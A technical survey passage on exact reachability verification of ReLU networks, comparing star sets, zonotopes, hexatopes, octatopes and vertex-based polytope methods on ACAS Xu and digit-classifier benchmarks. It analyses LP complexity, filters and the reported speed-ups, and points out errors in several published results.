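To check whether one zonotope contains another, it is enough to check one direction for each facet of the outer zonotope, provided it is full-dimensional. But a zonotope enclosure of the five ACAS Xu outputs can have about 707 million facets. Froese and colleagues prove that zonotope containment is coW[1]-hard with respect to the dimension d. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed-degree polynomial in the input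 size.

Their proof that enumeration is essentially optimal, which covers both containment and network verification, assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))) steps, which is slightly subexponential. The optimality result is therefore unproven, though it could still be true. The coW[1]-hardness and coNP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis.

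Star sets inherit the hardness, because every zonotope is a star set, but exact propagation doesn't need a containment test between star sets.

### The complexity of linear programming

The simplex method solves an LP by moving from corner to corner of the feasible set along its edges, improving the objective as it goes. It works well in practice, but Victor Klee and George Minty constructed LPs in 1972 on which it takes exponentially many steps. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves every LP in polynomial time.

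Khachiyan's bound is only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of bits in the data, even if the numbers of variables and constraints stay the same. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints.

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming was known. OpenAI released one on 24 November 2026, together with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). The conjecture held that a path with polynomially many edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron. Since it is false, no simplex method that moves only along edges between exact corners can run in polynomial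 time on every LP.

Practical solvers don't follow that model exactly. Huiberts notes that they slightly perturb the bounds or objective coefficients and use many floating-point tricks, and that simplex methods with perturbed bounds provably run in polynomial time. The smallest counterexample from the new construction has dimension around 10^(10^19), which is far too large to arise in verification. Short paths also exist if steps may leave the edges. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves a strongly polynomial bound on the number of steps along circuits, which are the possible edge directions when the right-hand sides of the constraints can change.

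The new LP algorithm changes little for star-set verifiers, for two reasons. First, they use floating-point numbers of fixed length, so the number of bits in the data is proportional to the number of entries, and Khachiyan's bound is already polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. Second, LPs with a fixed number of variables were never the difficult case in theory. With five variables and 310 constraints, one could solve every set of five constraints as equations and keep the best feasible solution. This takes about 23 billion attempts, which is impractically slow, but the number of attempts doesn't depend on the length of the numbers in the data and grows only polynomially with the number of constraints.

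Rounding errors are a more practical concern. Bak and colleagues solve their LPs with GLPK, a free floating-point library, and do not account for rounding. If the solver returns a lower bound slightly above zero when the true one is slightly below, the program skips a split and loses part of the reachable set. LP duality offers a way to check the answer. Suppose the weights λ ≥ 0 combine the predicate rows into the objective, so that λC equals row i of V. Every α in the predicate then satisfies

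V_i α = λCα ≤ λd,

so λd is a valid upper bound even if λ is not optimal. Solvers return such weights along with the optimum. If λC misses V_i by a small residual r, the program can add the largest value of rα over a box that contains the predicate, and round every operation upwards.

### A stored sample point

The sign test at a neuron doesn't require the full range of the neuron's input. Bak and colleagues store one point of each star set along with it and send the point through the same affine maps. If the neuron's input is positive at this point, its largest value over the set is also positive, and the program only has to compute the smallest. The neuron is stable if the smallest value is at least zero and unstable if it is negative, so one LP is enough. The same works with the signs reversed, and only a value of exactly zero at the stored point requires both LPs.

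After a split, the old sample point lies in one half. For the other half, the program uses the point where the LP found the opposite sign, so it never needs to search for a new sample.

In the running example, let the sample be the input (0.5, 0.25), which gives y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0.25. One LP finds the minimum y₁ = -2 at the input (-1, -1), so the first neuron is unstable. The original sample lies in the half with y₁ ≥ 0, and y₂ is positive there, so one more LP is enough to show that the second neuron is also unstable in this half. In the half with y₁ ≤ 0, the sample is (-1, -1), where y₂ is zero, so the test needs two LPs. The three sign tests take four LPs, compared with six without the sample.

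### A zonotope that ignores the cuts

Bak and colleagues carry a zonotope along with each star set to prove that neurons are stable, which a sample point cannot do. The zonotope starts as the input box and goes through the same affine maps as the star set, including those that set a coordinate to zero, but it skips the cuts. Since a cut only removes points, the zonotope always contains the star set. If the range formula shows that a neuron keeps one sign over the zonotope, the neuron also keeps that sign over the star set, and the program needs no LP. Otherwise the program uses the sample point and the LP.

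Unlike the zonotopes that enclose a ReLU with a parallelogram, this one never gains a generator. It also introduces no error into the result, because the program uses it only to rule out splits and the star set still determines every output. It takes very little memory because it shares its centre and generators with the star set, so the program has to store only a lower and an upper limit for each coefficient.

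On the piece of the example where both neurons are on, the two outputs add up to 2α₁. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives h₁ + h₂ + 3 = 2α₁ + 3. Over the full box this ranges from 1 to 5, so the neuron is stable and needs no LP. If the neuron instead receives h₁ + h₂ + 0.5, the range over the box is -1.5 to 2.5, so the program has to solve an LP. The LP shows that the neuron is stable, because α₁ is never negative on this piece.

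### Contracting the box

The zonotope becomes looser with each cut it omits. To tighten it, the program can shrink the box of coefficients after each split, as long as the box still contains the predicate. Solving two LPs per coefficient gives the smallest such box, so with five inputs the program solves ten LPs for each half of the split.

Bak and colleagues also give a rule that needs no LPs because it uses only the new constraint, fα ≤ g.

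1. Find the corner of the box where fα is smallest. Each α_j is at its lower limit if f_j ≥ 0 and at its upper limit otherwise.
2. Let s be g minus the value of fα at that corner. If s is negative, this half is empty.
3. If f_j is not zero, α_j can move away from that corner by at most s/|f_j|. If this is less than the width of its range, move the far limit inwards.

Koller and colleagues use the same rule to shrink their input sets.

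For the nonnegative half of a ReLU split, s is the largest value of the neuron's input over the box. For the other half, s is the negative of the smallest value. The rule therefore works best when a cut leaves only a thin slice. If the cut passes through the centre of the zonotope, the range of α_j shrinks only if α_j's generator contributes more than half of the range of the neuron's input. This becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows.

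For the cut y₁ ≥ 0 in the example, the constraint is -α₁ - α₂ ≤ 0. The left-hand side is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals -2, so s = 2. Each coefficient can move by 2, which is the full width of [-1, 1], so the box doesn't shrink. The cut y₂ ≥ 0 gives -α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, and again s = 2 and the box stays the same. But adding the two constraints gives -2α₁ ≤ 0, so together they restrict α₁ to [0, 1], while α₂ still ranges over [-1, 1].

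The one-constraint rule cannot find this, even if the program applies it to both constraints repeatedly. An LP can, because it may combine rows, here with weight λ = 1/2 on each cut in the notation above. With α₁ in [0, 1], 2α₁ + 0.5 now ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron in the next layer no longer needs an LP.

### How much time each step saves

Bak and colleagues measured the effect of each change on 180 ACAS Xu problems, which pair each of four properties with each of the 45 networks. The table shows the running times in seconds for the first network, which satisfies all four properties. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

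| Version | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut first, then test both halves for emptiness | over 600 | over 600 | 526 | 150 |
| Compute the smallest and largest value instead | 399 | 404 | 232 | 72 |
| Add the sample point | 166 | 159 | 116 | 34 |
| Add the zonotope without contraction | 159 | 165 | 80 | 22 |
| Compute ranges for a whole layer in advance | 129 | 128 | 58 | 16 |
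| Contract the box with one constraint | 50 | 46 | 58 | 16 |
| Use 12 threads | 10 | 10 | 12 | 4 |

Computing ranges in advance reduces the number of LPs because a neuron that is stable on a set is also stable on every subset of it. If the program finds that a neuron is stable before splitting the set on an earlier neuron, it does not have to repeat the test in either half. However, it must compute the ranges of unstable neurons again in each half.

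The zonotope without contraction hardly helps on properties 1 and 2, whose input sets are much larger. So many cuts accumulate that the uncut zonotope's range includes zero for most neurons. Contraction fixes this and makes the program more than twice as fast on both properties. On properties 3 and 4, the zonotope is already tight enough, and contraction makes no difference.

Contracting with LPs instead of the one-constraint rule gives a smaller box but took longer on all four problems, with times of 65, 67, 103 and 23 seconds. On property 3 it was slower than no contraction. With the one-constraint rule, a single thread solved 166 of the 180 problems within ten minutes, and 12 threads solved them all.

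The largest published speed-up is on property 9, where the optimised tool took 88 seconds and NNV, the original MATLAB implementation, took 12,576. Both explored the same 338,600 paths, so none of the 143-fold gain came from exploring fewer paths. However, the two programs are written in different languages, and the faster one used 12 threads. The times for property 3 on the first network help to separate these effects. NNV took 564 seconds, close to the 526 seconds of the slowest version in the table. Replacing the emptiness tests with range queries made the program 2.3 times as fast, solving fewer LPs made it another 4 times as fast, and multithreading made it nearly 5 times as fast again.

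Such gains can change which method is faster. On property 9, Neurify and ERAN, two tools that combine enclosures with refinement, took 393 and 318 seconds. They would be much faster than exact propagation as implemented in NNV, but they are slower than the optimised version. ERAN also relied on a division of the input set into 6,300 regions, chosen in advance for this property.

Exact propagation is still slow when a rough enclosure is enough, because it has to visit every path, however far the outputs are from the forbidden set. Property 1 forbids values above 1500 for an output that always stays below 1 on the first network. Neurify proved this in 0.1 seconds, while the optimised tool took 10 seconds. However, NNV's method of enclosing all outputs in a single star set proved only 68 of the 180 problems, and the exact method also solved those quickly.

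### Counting the linear programs

Running times depend on the solver and the code, so Bak, Dohmen and colleagues counted LPs instead. They compared several filters, which are enclosures that the program checks before it solves an LP on the star set. The table gives their counts for property 3 on network 1-6 and the totals.

| Filter | LPs for ranges | LPs for contraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
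| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope without contraction | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope with contraction | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope with contraction | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope with contraction | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

The uncontracted zonotope removes 88% of the range LPs and requires none of its own. Contraction with LPs removes another 7,770 but requires solving 12,765 new ones, so the total number of LPs rises, as it does on all seven problems in the comparison. This agrees with the earlier timings, where the one-constraint rule was faster than contraction with LPs.

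No filter could have reduced the number of range LPs below 1,886, because that many concern unstable neurons and a filter can only prove that a neuron is stable. To prove a neuron unstable without an LP, the program would need two stored points, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, and the experiment did not use sample points.

### Hexatopes and octatopes

Hexatopes and octatopes are star sets with restricted predicates. A zonotope's constraints bound one coefficient at a time. A hexatope also allows bounds on differences, α_i - α_j ≤ b, and an octatope allows every constraint of the form ±α_i ± α_j ≤ b. In the running example, the cuts are ±α₁ ± α₂ ≤ 0, so an octatope can store all the pieces exactly. In a real network, a cut usually involves all the inputs with different weights, so the program has to enclose the result in a larger hexatope or octatope.

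To find the tightest octatope with the same generators after a cut, the program maximises each permitted combination of coefficients over the old predicate and the new constraint. With five coefficients there are 50 combinations, compared with 10 limits for a box. The actual counts correspond almost exactly to 10 LPs per contraction for the zonotope, 30 for the hexatope and 90 for the octatope. The octatope's count is higher than 50, probably because a conversion doubles the number of coefficients and lists many constraints twice. If so, removing the duplicates would eliminate nearly half of the octatope's LPs, but it would still need far more than the zonotope.

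By the definitions of Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, every hexatope is an octatope, because a difference constraint is one of the forms that an octatope allows. Their paper nevertheless states that not every hexatope is an octatope. It also describes the two families as lying between zonotopes and star sets in expressive power, but they are more limited than star sets only when the number of coefficients is fixed, as it is in this filter. With enough coefficients, hexatopes can express every bounded polytope. The constraints 0 ≤ β₁ ≤ β₂ ≤ … ≤ β_k ≤ 1 involve only differences and single bounds, and they define a simplex with k + 1 corners. An affine map can send those corners to any k + 1 points, so it can produce any polytope with that many corners.

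The reason for restricting the predicate is that range queries then become flow problems. To maximise w·α subject to difference constraints, draw a node for each coefficient and one more for the number zero. Each constraint α_i - α_j ≤ b becomes an arrow from j to i that carries any amount of flow at a cost of b per unit. If w_i units must arrive at node i and stay there, the cost of the cheapest flow equals the maximum of w·α. (A negative w_i means that node i supplies flow.)

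For example, maximise α₁ + α₂ subject to α₁ ≤ 1 and α₂ - α₁ ≤ 0.5. One unit must reach each node. The arrow from zero to node 1 has weight 1, and the arrow from node 1 to node 2 has weight 0.5. Two units travel to node 1 and one of them continues to node 2, so the total is 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. This is the maximum of α₁ + α₂, reached at α = (1, 1.5). For an octatope, the program first replaces each α_i by (α_i⁺ - α_i⁻)/2, which turns sums into differences and doubles the number of nodes.

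Minimum-cost flow has had strongly polynomial algorithms for decades, which gave these families a theoretical advantage over star sets in 2024. The algorithm presented in the paper, Out-of-Kilter, isn't strongly polynomial, since its stated running time grows with the size of the demands, so the claimed advantage depends on other algorithms that the paper cites. Linear programming now has a strongly polynomial algorithm too, so this advantage is gone. Flow algorithms may still be faster because they exploit the structure of the problem.

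Flow solvers have so far been slower in practice than general LP solvers. Verifying property 4 on network 2-7 required 38,748 optimisations over octatopes. The flow solver in NetworkX, a Python library, took about 1.9 milliseconds per query and failed on 0.65% of them because of numerical problems. Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, took 0.17 milliseconds per query on the same constraints and never failed. In total, the queries took about 74 seconds with NetworkX and 7 seconds with Gurobi. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues attribute the gap to implementation, since Gurobi is highly optimised and flow solvers have received much less work. The problems also have only about ten nodes each, so the flow algorithms' better growth rate has little chance to make a difference.

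A faster flow solver alone would not make octatopes worthwhile. The program would have solved 38,748 range LPs without a filter. The octatope replaced these with the same number of flow problems, but the program still had to solve 861 range LPs and 49,860 LPs for contraction.

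## Exact reachability with and without vertex enumeration

Star-set methods need linear programs (LPs) because they don't enumerate vertices. Earlier exact verifiers stored sets as inequalities but relied on vertices for some computations. A later group of verifiers keeps the vertices throughout and needs no LPs to decide whether to split a set.

### The first polytope verifiers

Xiang and colleagues store the reachable set of each layer as a list of halfspace polytopes and use MPT, a MATLAB toolbox, for the geometry. For every polytope, their algorithm tries each on/off pattern of the next layer and adds that pattern's sign conditions to the polytope's inequalities. Their example network has 3 inputs and seven hidden layers of 7 neurons with random weights. The algorithm therefore tries 128 patterns per polytope at each layer, although seven planes divide three-dimensional space into at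 most 64 regions. The first layer produced 20 sets, and the full computation produced 1,250 polytopes in 1,238 seconds, or 705 seconds on four cores. For an ACAS Xu layer of 50 neurons, the algorithm would have to try about 10^15 patterns per polytope.

After adding the sign conditions, the algorithm should set every negative coordinate to zero. Theorem 2, the formula for the ReLU image of a polytope, leaves out the matrix P that does this, and so do the formula for a whole layer and the pseudocode. Without P, the formula returns the original polytope, except that points with no positive coordinates move to the origin. It can miss every true output. For the box [-2, -1] × [1, 2], it returns the box itself, while the true image is the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

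The program behind the example probably did apply the projection P, although the printed formula omits it. The paper's illustration of a ReLU shows the sets lying on the axes, and all 8,000 outputs that Xiang and colleagues sampled fell inside the computed set. But the omission makes the method look as if it needs less computation than it does. Random square matrices are almost certainly invertible, so without P every map before the output layer would be one-to-one, and the method would skip the hardest step for a halfspace polytope, which is computing its image under a many-to-one map.

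Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, also store halfspace polytopes in MPT, but they split on one neuron at a time and so process only patterns that occur. A polytope goes through a layer in five steps:

1. Apply the affine map.
2. Solve LPs for the range of every coordinate, and skip the neurons that are never negative.
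3. At an unstable neuron, make two copies and add one inequality to each.
4. Project the negative half onto the hyperplane where the coordinate is zero.
5. If the projected half lies inside the other half, delete it.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 use inequalities, while steps 1 and 4 are easier with vertices. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang et al., 2020) says that earlier polytope methods therefore converted between the two descriptions. The conversion can happen at every layer and again for every half that collapses.

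The number of corners limits these conversions. An ACAS Xu piece can have 310 inequalities, and by Peter McMullen's upper bound theorem, a five-dimensional polytope with that many inequalities has at most 93,942 corners. With ten inputs and the same 300 neurons, a piece can have up to 320 inequalities, and the bound rises to about 25 billion corners. Real pieces have far fewer inequalities because most neurons never cause a split, but the worst case grows steeply with the number of inputs.

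On six ACAS Xu problems with four cores, the tool of Tran, Musau and colleagues took between 249 seconds, for 16 output polytopes, and 4,638 seconds, for 345. The time per polytope was 10 to 16 seconds. The final safety check never took more than 3 seconds. The last two layers usually took more than half of the time, because by then there are many polytopes, each with many inequalities.

The same tool handled image classifiers with 784 inputs, but only 7 pixels could vary, so the input box had 128 corners. It took 244 seconds on one core for a network with 141 neurons and 685 seconds for one with 250. When Tran and colleagues later let all 784 pixels vary, they left out the polytope method because it cannot handle input sets of that dimension.

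### How a star set avoids the conversions

If a star set starts with c = 0 and V = I, its coefficients α remain the network's inputs in every later layer. Applying a layer's affine map or setting a coordinate to zero changes only c and V, and each split adds one inequality to the predicate of each half. The inequalities never have to be rewritten in the current layer's coordinates, the step for which halfspace polytopes need variable elimination or vertex enumeration. At the end of a path, the inequalities define the inputs that follow it, and V and c give their outputs.

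### The complete set of violating inputs

Because the predicate describes inputs, the program can also find every input that causes a violation. Let the forbidden outputs be U = {y : Hy ≤ g}. By the formula for a halfspace cut, an input α on a given path produces a forbidden output exactly when

HVα ≤ g - Hc.

Adding these rows to the predicate leaves only the violating inputs that follow that path. Every input follows at least one path, so the union of these sets over all paths is the complete set of violating inputs.

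In the running example, suppose that sums h₁ + h₂ of 1.5 or more are forbidden. The four paths give:

| Neurons | Sum of the outputs | Violating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| both on | 2α₁ | α₁ ≥ 0.75 and \|α₂\| ≤ α₁ |
| only the first on | α₁ + α₂ | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5 and α₂ ≥ α₁ |
| only the second on | α₁ - α₂ | α₁ - α₂ ≥ 1.5 and α₂ ≤ -α₁ |
| both off | 0 | none |

Within the input square, the first region is a trapezoid of area 0.4375 and the next two are triangles of area 0.0625 each. The three regions together cover 9/64 of the square. Their union is not convex, so no single star set could represent it.

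The polytope tool's subset test would lose part of this answer. At both neurons of the example, the negative half collapses onto an edge of the other half, so the program deletes it. The one remaining triangle contains every output of the layer, so the safety verdict is correct. But the deleted sets came from different inputs, including the two small triangles, which make up two ninths of the violating inputs. To find all the violating inputs, a verifier has to keep sets even when other sets already contain their outputs.

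Tran and colleagues built the full set of violating inputs for ACAS Xu network 2-8, using the inputs of property 3. They declared outputs unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" was at least 15.8 and the score for a strong right turn was at most 15.09. Of the 421 star sets in the reachable set, 60 overlapped the unsafe region. Building the set of violating inputs took 0.99 seconds, excluding the time to compute the reachable set. As they point out, random simulation often finds one violating input easily. However, no number of samples can show that a list of violations is complete. They also suggest using the set as a source of adversarial inputs for retraining.

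### Keeping the corners instead

Tran and colleagues believed in 2019 that only their method could construct this set. Within a year, Yang and colleagues constructed it with a different method, which stores each piece as an input polytope, a matrix M and a vector d. The piece's outputs are Mx + d for all x in the polytope. The method describes the polytope by its corners and its face lattice, which records all the faces (corners, edges, polygons and so on, up to the whole polytope) and which faces contain which others.

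To test neuron j, the program evaluates M_jx + d_j at every corner, where M_j is row j of M. The neuron is unstable exactly when some of these values are positive and others are negative, so the test doesn't require solving an LP.

At an unstable neuron, the program updates the lattice instead of recomputing it. Each face with vertices strictly on both sides of the cut splits into two faces of the same dimension, and its cross-section becomes a new face one dimension lower. For example, cutting an edge adds a vertex, and cutting a polygon adds an edge. Every other face goes unchanged to the side it lies on, or to both sides if it lies within the cut. If one split face contains another, its cross-section contains the other's cross-section.

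In the running example, y₁ = α₁ + α₂ is 2, 0, 0 and -2 at the corners (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1) of the input square, so the first neuron is unstable. The half with y₁ ≥ 0 keeps the first three corners, where y₂ = α₁ - α₂ is 0, 2 and -2, so the second neuron is unstable there too. The edge from (1, -1) to (-1, 1) is the only one that crosses the cut y₂ = 0, and it adds a new corner at (0, 0). Both neurons are on in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, -1) and (0, 0). The other half works the same way. The three sign tests use only the values at the corners, so they require no LPs, while a star set with a stored sample point needed four.

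Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions. A ten-dimensional cube has 59,049 faces, and the lattice must also record how they fit together. Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, turned to a more compact record, the facet-vertex incidence matrix. It has one row per facet and one column per corner, and *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) defines its entries as 1 if the facet contains the corner and 0 otherwise. For the ten-dimensional cube, that makes 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 bits. Before the second cut, the half with y₁ ≥ 0 has this matrix:

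| Facet | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | (-1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| α₂ ≤ 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix encodes the whole lattice, because every face is the intersection of the facets that contain it. So two corners share an edge exactly when no third corner lies on every facet that contains both. Comparing columns is therefore enough to find the edges that cross a cut.

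The program can also use the matrix to remove redundant inequalities. When the second cut removes (-1, 1), the row for α₂ ≤ 1 has only one corner left. A side of a polygon needs two, so the program can drop the row. This leaves three inequalities. The star set for the same piece has six, and testing each one for redundancy would require an LP.

The method in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) keeps no such record. It stores only the corners, so it has to find the edges by solving a feasibility problem for every pair of corners. This checks whether the pair's midpoint is a weighted average of corners that leaves out one of the two. If it is, the pair is not an edge. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so there are 496 pairs to check. After each ReLU, the method also solves a problem for each point to find those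 that are no longer corners.

Zago and colleagues report that their exact algorithm beats earlier results on ACAS Xu, but as printed it can miss outputs in three or more dimensions. It cuts the polytope along all coordinate hyperplanes at once and builds each part from the old corners, the points where old edges cross a hyperplane, and the origin if the polytope contains it. This leaves out corners where two cuts meet inside a face. For the cube [-1, 1]³, the all-positive part lacks the corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The layer maps (1, 0.2, 0.2) to itself, but none of the computed sets contains it, so a violation there would go unnoticed. Cutting along one hyperplane at a time and updating the edges after each cut would fix this.

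### Timings and the Veritex tool

Yang and colleagues timed the face-lattice method against NNV (the star-set tool), Reluplex (a solver that extends the simplex method to ReLU constraints) and Marabou (the successor of Reluplex). The face-lattice method was usually faster than all three, though Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode was faster on one network, N4. ReluVal, which bounds outputs with symbolic intervals and splits the inputs, was faster on properties 1 and 4. Wherever NNV finished, it produced the same number of sets as the face-lattice method, as expected, since both methods are exact and follow the same on/off patterns.

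These timings have two limitations. Those for property 2 exclude the work of computing the reachable sets, which were reused from property 1 because it has the same inputs. Such reuse is a legitimate benefit of computing the whole reachable set, but a solver that starts afresh for each property doesn't have it. More importantly, beating NNV doesn't establish that enumerating vertices is faster than solving LPs, because the optimised star-set tool of Bak and colleagues was 143 times as fast as NNV on property 9.

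The lattice method also maps unsafe outputs back to the inputs that produce them. For ACAS Xu network 1-2, these inputs form a union of 104 polytopes. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) extends this backtracking to networks with max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. The extended method keeps the vertices of each input region paired with their images and splits both lists together.

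*Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, presents Veritex, a Python tool that combines the lattice and the incidence matrix. Given a network and a list of safety properties, Veritex computes the exact output set or an enclosure of it, and the entire set of unsafe inputs. It can also repair the network by computing the unsafe part of the reachable set and retraining with a loss function that measures the distance to the safe region, as described in Yang's 2022 dissertation, *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems*. The dissertation also describes a faster analysis that follows only selected, sensitive neurons. This analysis returns only part of the reachable set, so it can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

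### One input polytope, two ways to query it

A star set and a piece in the face-lattice method contain the same information: a polytope of inputs and an affine map from those inputs to the current layer. The star set's basis matrix V is the map's matrix M, and its centre c is the map's offset d. The star set stores the polytope as inequalities, while the lattice method stores it as corners with their incidences.

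This separation is the advantage both methods have over the first polytope verifiers. Affine maps change the matrix and the vector, and cuts change the input polytope, so neither operation requires a conversion. The separation also keeps the lattice valid. When the first neuron of the example is off, the layer sends the input vertices (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1) to (0, 2), (0, -2) and (0, 0). The third image is not a vertex of the resulting segment, so an incidence record kept in the layer's own coordinates would no longer be valid. The record for the input polytope stays valid because (-1, -1) is still a vertex there. A method can therefore list vertices and still have fast affine maps. The choice between LPs and vertices only affects how a program finds the range of a neuron over the input polytope.

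Vertex enumeration has the advantage when few inputs vary. The initial ACAS Xu box has five dimensions and 32 vertices, so finding a neuron's range takes 32 evaluations of a function of five variables, or 160 multiplications. This number rises as cuts create more vertices, but each sign test is still a simple scan over the vertices, so the program can prune branches without solving linear programs.

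Each additional varying input doubles the number of corners of the input box but adds only one variable and two inequalities to an LP. With twenty varying inputs, the box already has more than a million corners. With 784 varying pixels, it has too many corners to store, but Tran and colleagues ran exact propagation with star sets on such inputs and proved a network of 140 neurons robust to small disturbances. The number of corners depends on the dimension of the input set, not the size of the network's input layer. If only seven pixels of an image can change, the box has 128 corners, and keeping them may well be faster than solving LPs.

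## Measured comparisons on verification benchmarks

In 2019, Tran and colleagues ran polytopes, zonotopes and star sets on the same 17 ACAS Xu problems: property 1 on one network, property 2 on five and property 3 on eleven. They also ran Reluplex and DeepPoly, which keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. The exact polytope and star methods used 90 cores, and the over-approximate methods used one. According to the results, all 17 problems are safe.

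| Method | Problems proved safe | Time per problem (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes, exact | 10 | 233 to 2,759, and 7 timeouts at 3,600 |
| Star sets, exact | 17 | 6 to 1,481 |
| Reluplex, exact | 17 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Zonotope enclosure | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| DeepPoly enclosure | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Star-set enclosure | 14 | 5.5 to 13.8 |

### Checking the headline figures

On the ten problems that the polytope method finished, the exact star method was 36 to 80 times as fast, and 50 times on average. Tran and colleagues report an average of more than 70. They count six of the seven timeouts as if the polytope method had finished after exactly one hour, and leave out the seventh, property 1, where the same assumption gives a factor of only 2.4. The factors for the timeouts are valid lower limits, but including property 1 reduces the average over all 17 problems to 65.

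Both programs come from the same group, split on one neuron at a time and ran on the same number of cores, so comparing them isolates the effect of the representation better than most comparisons do. But the polytope program relies on conversions between inequalities and vertices, which a better polytope program could often avoid. The factor of 50 therefore applies to that implementation, not to halfspace polytopes in general.

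The reported average speedup of 19 times for exact star sets over Reluplex depends on running the star method on 90 cores, while Reluplex uses only one. For property 3 on network 2-8, the star method took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on ten and 31 on ninety. Reluplex took 653 seconds, so the star method's whole advantage on this problem comes from parallel computing. If ninety cores help about as much on the other problems, the average speedup also comes entirely from parallel computing.

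The enclosures all ran on one core, so their times are easier to compare. The star-set enclosure took roughly 70 to 200 times as long as the zonotope and proved nearly three times as many problems. Most of its runs took between 5.5 and 6 seconds. The printed algorithm solves two LPs for each of the 300 neurons, which works out at about 10 milliseconds per LP. Tran and colleagues reimplemented DeepPoly in their own tool with LPs for the neuron ranges, so its times here are weak evidence of how fast the original is.

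### Robustness of image classifiers

The second experiment in the 2019 paper used five networks that recognise handwritten digits. It measured how much all 784 pixels of one image of the digit 1 could change before a method failed to prove the network robust. A larger limit is better, and the search for each limit was accurate to 0.0001.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Star-set enclosure | Exact star sets |
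|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timeout |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timeout |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timeout |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timeout |

The star-set enclosure improved on the zonotope by 4%, 16% and 24% on the networks with several hidden layers, but did not improve on it for the two networks with one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, every method starts from exact neuron ranges, with no earlier errors to widen them.

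Exact propagation certified at least 21% more than the star-set enclosure on the smallest network, then ran out of memory. On the other four, it reached the one-hour time limit. These results are for a single image, so they don't show how large the differences usually are.

### All 45 ACAS Xu networks

A year later, in *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks, using four cores of a desktop computer. They left out the polytope method because it timed out on most networks. Each property holds on 42 of the 45 networks.

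| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Total seconds | Property 4: proved safe | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope enclosure | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Star-set enclosure | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Exact star sets | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 | 42 | 27 |
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 | 42 | 11,880 |

The star-set enclosure still proves far more networks safe than the zonotope does, but it now fails to prove about a quarter to a third of the safe networks, whereas in 2019 it proved all eleven property 3 problems. The difference in running time has also shrunk, to a factor of 17 on property 3 and a factor of 4 on property 4. The program now estimates neuron ranges from the limits of the coefficients, which avoids solving many linear programs (LPs).

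The paper reports that the star-set enclosure was eight times as fast as ReluVal on property 3 but decided only 29 of the 45 networks, while ReluVal decided all of them. ReluVal was 3 times as fast as exact star sets on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4. The paper's text gives 19 proofs for DeepPoly on property 3, but its table gives 10.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In 2019, the zonotope proved property 3 on four networks, but in 2020 it did so on only two of all 45. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also lists property 2 as violated on all five networks listed as safe in the 2019 table, judging by the order of the problems. A correct enclosure can't prove a violated property, yet the star-set enclosure proved property 2 on two of the five. Smaller input sets in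 2019 would explain both discrepancies, and they seem more likely than a bug because Reluplex also found the five networks safe. Either way, the 2019 counts shouldn't be read as results on the standard ACAS Xu properties.

### The current release of NNV

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the tool, which extends star sets to videos, graph neural networks and networks with uncertain weights. For uncertain weights, the paper compares star sets with two other methods on a digit classifier. When the weights of one layer could vary by 0.2% of their range, star sets proved 69 of 100 images safe, while an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved 13.

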